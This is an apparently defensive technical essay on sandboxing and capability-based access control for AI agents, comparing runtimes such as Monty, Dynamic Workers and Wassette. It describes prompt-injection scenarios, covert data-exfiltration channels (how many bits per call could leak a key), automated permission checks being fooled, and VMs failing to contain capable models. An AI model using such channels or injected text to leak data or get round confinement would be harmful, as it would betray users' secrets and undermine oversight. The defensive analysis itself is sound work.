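|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 83% | 98% | 30,649 | 4,474 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 83% | 86% | 15,282 | 4,255 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 41% | 50% | 80,936 | 8,187 |

On the average task, Qwen used less than a sixth as many tokens in code mode as with ordinary calls, and Gemma used less than a third. These results come from development tests whose tool descriptions included hints, and a separate test confirmed the advantage for only two of the three models. They also don't show how much a restricted interpreter adds to token use. But one or two retries per task would not cancel out savings of this size.

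### Shells, compilers and existing repositories

The argument fails when an agent has to work with existing software. If Ana asks an agent to fix a bug in her book club's website, the model can choose how to write its own helper programs, but not the website's language, its libraries or the tool that runs its tests. These are all part of the installed base, and the agent needs them to find out whether its fix works.

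Coding agents rely heavily on the shell. *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents* (2026) found that the tools they used most were for editing files, running Unix shell commands and viewing files. In *TensorBench* (2026), where agents worked on the code of a mathematical framework, Claude 4.7 made an average of 69 tool calls per task, and shell commands were the largest category.

Agents use existing programs for other work too. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026) tested coding agents on questions about sound, images and video. The agents called programs such as ffmpeg, which converts video and audio, and tesseract, which reads text in images. A model could write a replacement for a small part of ffmpeg, but doing so for each question would make little sense. Even with a full Linux system, problems with tools or their environment caused 21%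 of one agent's failures.

Another commenter on Hacker News dismissed Monty as little more than a safe calculator, because useful programs read files and send web requests. Host functions can do both, but providing one for every compiler option and shell command would amount to rebuilding a shell. Pydantic's developers responded to similar objections in the discussion by saying that Monty is for calling tools and isn't meant to compete with sandboxes in which an agent uses a whole computer.

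### Two kinds of sandbox

Companies that sell sandboxes have mostly settled on a narrow, fast sandbox for short generated programs and a full Linux system for everything else.

Cloudflare offers Dynamic Workers, which run code in isolates, and Containers and Sandboxes, which run it in Linux containers. One parent Worker can use both kinds. Lumenize runs short JavaScript checks in isolates and plans to use containers for a TypeScript checker, a native program that can't run in an isolate. Containers start more slowly and cost more. Lumenize estimates that a small container that runs all month and is busy a fifth of the time costs about $10, excluding several other charges.

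Pydantic reached a similar position after testing code mode with Monty. Its *Logfire sandboxes* reports, without giving numbers, that most cases ran in Monty but a few needed standard Python or a whole virtual machine. Pydantic therefore plans a single interface for choosing where code runs. A developer would write `provider='monty'` for the small interpreter or `provider='modal'` for standard Python on the servers of Modal, a cloud company, where the program could install packages such as NumPy.

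The interface uses the messages Monty already exchanges with its host. In the full version, a container runs a small program that passes the same messages to the standard Python interpreter. If Ana's host offers a function called `read_letter`, generated code can call it in either sandbox.

The two settings differ a good deal in security, however, because code in standard Python can read the files in its container and start other programs there. So the container shouldn't hold anything Ana wants to keep secret, and a developer who changes the setting should check which hosts the new sandbox can contact.

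Deno built its hosted sandbox for model-written code on microVMs, even though its runtime is known for permission flags. According to Deno's documentation, the hypervisor isolates each microVM and Deno wipes the disk afterwards. Agents can run shell commands and code in other languages inside the sandbox, neither of which the flags could have confined.

Full Linux sandboxes have moved capabilities to the boundary of the virtual machine. Programs inside have ambient authority over the whole machine, as they would on any Linux computer. The host controls only what it puts in and what it lets out, through shared directories, network rules and credential proxies. KeyNIX made the same trade-off, using a Unix keeper instead of a virtual machine.

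An agent can use both kinds of sandbox for one task. Ana's agent could run the website's tests in a virtual machine that has a copy of the repository, no network access and no token. A generated program in a narrow sandbox could start the tests through one host function and report a failure through `createIssue`. A malicious library in the repository could then damage the copy but could not use Ana's token. It could still inject instructions into the test results, and a model that followed them might open a misleading issue.

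The developer, not the model, should decide which work goes to which sandbox. Otherwise an attacker could inject instructions telling the model to request the Linux system whenever the narrow sandbox blocks an operation, with the plausible justification that the program needs full Python.

### Could models port the old tools?

Models might also make existing tools easier to rewrite. Current coding agents can manage a small MCP server, and some capability systems show what needs to change. CloudABI's compiler errors pointed to every call that needed replacing, and FreeBSD's trace lists the operations that Capsicum would refuse. An agent could work through such a list with little supervision.

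There is hardly any direct evidence of how well AI can port existing tools. Microsoft says the Wassette project is exploring AI tools to help port MCP servers, but gives no results. *Reasoning from Traces* (2026) uses agents to repair discrepancies in WebAssembly programs, which is only one part of porting. A useful test would have a model port several hundred existing MCP servers, then count how many still passed their tests and how many permissions each needed.

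A model trying to make a program work may ask for more access than the program needs, and the port would still pass its tests with access to the whole home directory. Tests can also miss mistakes like the lost compression level in gzip, where the program ran without errors but did the wrong thing. A person should therefore review each port's permissions, which is much quicker than reviewing all its code.

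Someone also has to keep a port up to date. CloudABI's developers tried to get their changes accepted into the original projects, because otherwise they had to apply them again to each new version. Models make that work easier to repeat, and could port each release of an MCP server as it appeared, even if its author had no interest in WebAssembly.

Another approach is to make WebAssembly more like Unix, so that tools need fewer changes. WASIX adds system features that WASI lacks, and its developers list bash, curl, Git and Python among the software it can run. Programs that use these additions need a runtime that supports them, such as Wasmer, so they won't run unchanged in Wassette. If WASIX became common, a coding agent could run a shell inside WebAssembly, along with the programs that the shell started. Those programs would share the file and network access that the host had given the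 shell, so Git could read everything that the compiler could.

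## Which lessons of earlier capability systems hold for agents

KeyKOS and its successors were never widely used, but their designers learned five lessons about controlling access that are relevant to agents. These lessons mostly hold for the programs that a model writes, but less well for the model itself, which decides what to do based on text that an attacker may have written.

### Names that carry their own rights

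Tymshare's compiler used one mechanism to identify the file it should write to and another to get permission to write to it. Hardy took this separation as a sign of bad design and argued that a single reference should do both. Miller and colleagues call the resulting property "no designation without authority", meaning that a program can't refer to a resource unless it has the right to use it.

Access lists can't provide this, because a program picks a resource by a name that anyone can write, and the system checks the list afterwards. Rajani, Garg and Rezk later proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that access control and object capabilities are fundamentally different.

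Three flaws in agent runtimes support Hardy's argument. MCP's Filesystem server let programs into sibling directories with similar names, Deno on macOS failed to block a forbidden file when its name was spelled differently, and Vercel's firewall could approve one host name while the request went to another. All three arose because the software controlled access by comparing names. A binding for one chat room avoids this problem because the generated program never supplies the room's name.

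Models are harder to fit into a capability system because they read and write text and can't hold an object reference. The host has to turn the model's words into references, and an attacker can try to make it choose the wrong one. Code mode makes this step safer because when a model writes `CHAT_ROOM`, the runtime looks for that name only among the few bindings the program received.

Text is also easy to leak. Miller and colleagues contrast systems that keep capabilities separate from ordinary data with "password capability systems", in which a capability is a string of bits that works for anyone who knows it. API keys and sharing links for online documents work this way. An agent that has read a sharing link can paste it into an email. A program can't leak a Cloudflare stub like this, because the stub's text would give a stranger no access. PORTICO ties each handle to one task, so a copied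 handle is useless in any other task.

Miller and colleagues add that even a proper capability prevents the confused deputy problem only if its holder uses it for its intended purpose. Unlike a compiler's code, a model's behaviour can't guarantee this. A model with access to both private data and outgoing mail therefore needs a further check, such as CaMeL's labels.

### Choosing a file as a way of granting access

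People usually open a document in a word processor by picking it in a dialog. Yee (2004), in *Aligning Security and Usability*, proposed that picking the document should also give the word processor access to it. The word processor would start without access to any of the user's documents. The operating system would show the dialog and pass the program an open handle to the chosen file instead of its name, and users would notice no difference.

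Yee calls this "security by designation" and contrasts it with "security by admonition", in which the system warns users or asks them to confirm. People who choose a file know why the program needs it, but people who answer a prompt may not, because the program started the request. When prompts are frequent, people also learn to click without reading them.

The same idea works for email. In Yee's design, selecting Ben in the system's address book would give a program a "mail handle" that can send messages only to Ben.

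*User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) extended the approach to cameras, location and other resources. Applications include special buttons that the system controls, and clicking the camera button grants permission to take a picture. The system activates a button only after it has been fully visible in one place for at least 200 milliseconds, so an application can't slip it under the user's finger. The system also accepts only clicks that come from the user. That rule would be essential when an agent operates a computer through its screen, because the agent could otherwise click the button and grant itself access.

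Some of this carries over directly to agents. When Ana drops `bank.txt` into the conversation and asks for a grammar check, the host can give the generated program a function that reads only that file. If she picks Ben from her address book, the host can add a function that writes only to him. She doesn't have to answer a separate permission prompt for either.

This is harder if Ana asks for "the letter about higher fees" and doesn't know which file it is. The agent has to read several letters before anyone can choose one. The host could run the search in a sandbox that can read the folder but not send anything, then show Ana the matching letters in its own dialog. Only the letter she picked would go to the next step. The dialog should show the letters themselves, because injected text could make the model describe them falsely.

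### What happens when users get prompts instead

Agents make so many choices during a long task that most products can't have users designate every resource. Many show permission prompts instead, and these work badly. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts in Claude Code.

Most of those requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran a test in which 1,053 paid testers each saw one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

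Anthropic used these results to justify making the check its default, and the testers might have taken more care with their own code. Still, the decline over a session fits Yee's argument about frequent prompts. The automated check seems better than a tired user, but it isn't a firm boundary. Even after Anthropic strengthened it, it missed 7% of the attacks that Apollo Research designed to fool it.

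Prompts can also be impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents and files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

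Standing rules might reduce the number of prompts. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested them with 113 people from outside the software industry. The participants supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. One group answered a prompt for every action, and another answered only the prompts that a model passed on. The third group first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

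| | Approve every action | A model reviews first | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142.1 s | 120.0 s | 128.8 s |

The group with rules did worst because its members rarely decided in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The 16 "never" rules blocked every action they covered. Yan's late recruits all went into this group, so assignment was not fully random, and only the difference from approving every action was statistically reliable. The result still counts against the idea that users will protect themselves if they can write their own rules.

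Participants who approved every action in Yan's study did much better than Anthropic's testers. The tests differ in many ways, but Yan's used only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language. Fewer and clearer prompts may well help.

An agent's claims about what data it needs also influence what people share. When an agent in Wu and colleagues' study presented unnecessary data as necessary, participants shared it 78.2% of the time, and none set every permission correctly.

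Wu and colleagues propose predicting users' decisions from their earlier ones. After interviewing 18 software practitioners and surveying 115, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *Let the Agent Do It?* against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A system that learned from a tired user could repeat the user's mistakes.

It may be better to grant access when the user approves a plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of individual requests. Many of those rejections probably have nothing to do with security, but they suggest that people read plans. If a plan listed the files and recipients involved, the host could respond to Ana's approval by granting access to only those. Yee's lesson therefore still holds, but for agents the user's choice has to come at the start of a task or between its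 steps.

### Smaller libraries

A programming language can stop programs from inventing references and still be unsafe if its standard library lets them open any file by name. Joe-E, a restricted form of Java, therefore limits Java's libraries as well as the language. Google's Caja did much the same for JavaScript on web pages. This process, called taming, means going through an existing library and blocking the functions that give a program access nobody has passed to it. Pyodide's open bridge to JavaScript, which n8n tried and failed to close, shows what can happen without taming.

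Monty and micropython-wasm avoid most of this work by leaving the dangerous parts out and letting the host add functions. A developer who writes `read_letter()` for one task only has to review that function instead of an entire library. This approach is much easier for agents than it was for Java, because newly generated programs don't depend on the old libraries.

The old problem returns when a developer gives generated code access to an existing library. Suppose Ana's host loads her club's accounts into a table with pandas, the Python data library, and passes the table to a program in Monty. The program needs to calculate totals, but a pandas table also has a `to_csv` method, which saves the table to any path. If the host allowed `'all'` methods, the program could overwrite one of Ana's files, even though Monty has no file access of its own. The host should allow only the methods required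 for the calculation.

Developers may also make a new interface too broad. Cloudflare's MCP server and ToolPro each give programs a single function that covers everything the service offers, without the restriction that taming is supposed to add. The lesson holds for agents, though it now applies mainly to the functions developers write for them.

### Access that the host can switch off

Critics of capability systems long claimed that nobody could take a capability back. Miller and colleagues call this the "irrevocability myth". They concede that nobody can remove a reference from a program that holds it, but a forwarder lets the owner make that reference useless. In JavaScript, a forwarder for Ana's letter could look like this:

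```js
function makeRevocable(letter) {
  let target = letter;
  return {
    forwarder: {
      read() {
        if (target === null) throw new Error("Access revoked");
        return target.read();
      },
    },
    revoke() { target = null; },
  };
}
```

The host gives `forwarder` to the grammar checker and keeps `revoke`. Calling `revoke` clears `target`, so any later call to `read` produces an error.

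This works because the checker calls `read` the same way on the forwarder as on the letter. Miller and colleagues point out that the common comparison of capabilities to door keys hides this possibility, since the owner of a door can't recall a key that someone has copied.

A forwarder for a folder must also wrap every object it returns in another forwarder that uses the same switch. If its `open` method returned a letter directly, the checker could keep reading that letter after the host had revoked the folder.

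Developers can build such a switch in any runtime that lets the host supply functions or objects, including Dynamic Workers, Monty and micropython-wasm. But they have to write it themselves, and the examples for these products usually leave it out. The credential proxies at Cloudflare and Vercel can change their rules while a sandbox is running. Wassette rereads a component's policy for each call, so a change applies from the next call.

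Permission flags are less flexible. Deno's flags stay in force until the process ends unless the host uses a permission broker, and Node.js has no equivalent to that broker.

Someone or something must also decide when an agent's access should end. Ana is unlikely to watch a long task and revoke access to each file at the right moment. Santos-Grueiro's PORTICO ends a grant when a trusted event occurs, such as a passing test. A simpler method is to start a new sandbox for every program, so that access ends when the program does. This doesn't revoke permissions that exist outside the sandbox, such as Wassette's stored policies or a GitHub token.

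### What confinement can't stop

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, showed that it is hard to stop a program from leaking a customer's private data to the program's owner, even after the system has blocked all unauthorised access. The program could leave the data in a file for the owner to collect, or hide it in a legitimate output, such as the amount on the customer's bill. It could also use a covert channel, something not meant for communication, for example by slowing the computer down in a pattern that another program can detect.

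Agent tools have many legitimate outputs. If Ana's grammar checker looks up words in an online dictionary, the dictionary's operator can see which words are in her letter. A hostile checker could send much more by using a code to choose which words it looks up.

Lampson's remedy is for the customer to determine everything that goes into such a channel. Ana's host could download the whole dictionary in advance, so that the look-ups no longer depend on her letter. A cheaper option is to limit how much information can get out. Suppose a generated program may send an outside service only a whole number from 1 to 100. Each call then carries at most

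log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits

A hostile program could send a 256-bit key in 39 calls. Within Monty's default limit of 1,000 calls per session, it could send about 830 bytes. Call limits like this protect large document collections reasonably well but do little to protect keys, which should stay out of the sandbox.

Lampson also requires a confined program to keep no memory between calls, since it could otherwise collect data from one user and return it to another. A long-lived Python session doesn't meet this requirement. Wassette and IronClaw partly meet it by starting a fresh instance for every call, but a tool with permission to write files could still store data in them.

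In agent systems, output from a sandbox can do harm even if it contains no secrets, because something outside the sandbox may trust it. For example, the model may follow instructions hidden in the checker's "corrections". Programs on the host have also acted on files that sandboxed coding agents wrote.

Another of Lampson's rules is that if a confined program calls a program the customer doesn't trust, the second program must be confined too. By the same reasoning, a model that reads the checker's output shouldn't have unrestricted use of Ana's mail tool. Few of the agent runtimes follow this rule. Most confine the generated program but not the model or its other tools. CaMeL comes closest, since its labels follow data from one tool to the next.

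### The systems side by side

The table compares the systems on the five lessons. It leaves out Hyperlight because the answers depend on the functions each developer adds to it.

| System | Does a reference carry the right? | Who decides what the code can use? | How wide is the interface? | Can the host end access early? | What can still carry data out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassette | For directories, not network hosts | User, administrator or agent | WASI functions within a policy | From the next call | Results, permitted hosts |
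| Deno flags | No | Whoever starts the program | Deno's functions within the flags | With a permission broker | Output, permitted hosts |
| Node.js flags | No | Whoever starts the program | Node's functions within the flags | By stopping the process | Output, any host if the network is on |
| Pyodide on a server | No, with the default bridge | Whoever configures the JavaScript runtime | Whatever JavaScript can do there | Depends on the JavaScript runtime | Anything the JavaScript runtime permits |
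| micropython-wasm | Yes, if a function serves one resource | Developer | Host functions and one read-only directory | If the functions have a switch | Results, host functions |
| Monty | Yes, for wrapped objects | Developer | Chosen functions, methods and directories | If the functions have a switch | Results, host functions |
| Dynamic Workers | Yes, for bindings | Developer | Chosen methods, plus the internet unless blocked | If the methods have a switch | Results, bindings |
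| Credential proxies | No | Developer | Web requests that fit the rules | Yes, at Cloudflare and Vercel | Permitted requests |
| IronClaw's WebAssembly tools | No | Permissions file | Four kinds of permission | By stopping the call | Results, permitted requests |
| ToolPro | No | The service | One function for all operations | If the service refuses later calls | Results, permitted operations |
| CaMeL | No | Policy author, sometimes the user | Tools with a policy each | A policy checks every call | Approved calls, gaps in the labels |
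| PORTICO | Yes | Author of the task's contract | Tools in a catalogue | Yes, after a trusted event | Text the agent has already read |
| LACUNA | Yes | Developer | Typed functions | When a block of code ends | Capabilities the task needs |

None of these systems seems to include a trusted dialog like Yee's. A host could add one to Monty or Dynamic Workers without changing the runtime, and it would probably help users more than another kind of prompt.

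### Why a virtual machine may be the better default

Getting this right takes a lot of work, and many developers would do better to start with a container or virtual machine. If Ana's agent repairs her book club's website in an offline virtual machine without secrets, nobody has to write a narrow interface or answer prompts. When the task is done, Ana deletes the machine, which ends all access at once.

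Hardy's experience also supports simple designs. He found that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had more of the disadvantages of both than the advantages. An agent with carefully designed bindings and an unrestricted shell has this problem, because it can use the shell to bypass the bindings.

Sandboxes take more effort on a user's own computer than in the cloud. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because users have to configure each new capability. According to Ubl and Arora, few people use the sandboxes in desktop coding agents because these sandboxes can cause compatibility problems. In the cloud, a developer can build a virtual machine around the software that an agent needs. Ubl and Arora's company sells such machines, but the history of Capsicum and CloudABI suggests that the two are right that compatibility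 matters.

Dinaburg (2026) reports in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* that virtual machines have also failed to contain capable models in tests. Running the virtual machine on a separate computer is therefore safer than running it on the laptop that holds Ana's letters and keys.

A virtual machine is also not enough once the agent needs Ana's mail or her GitHub account. A sensible approach is to start with an empty machine and add a narrow function whenever a task needs something outside it.
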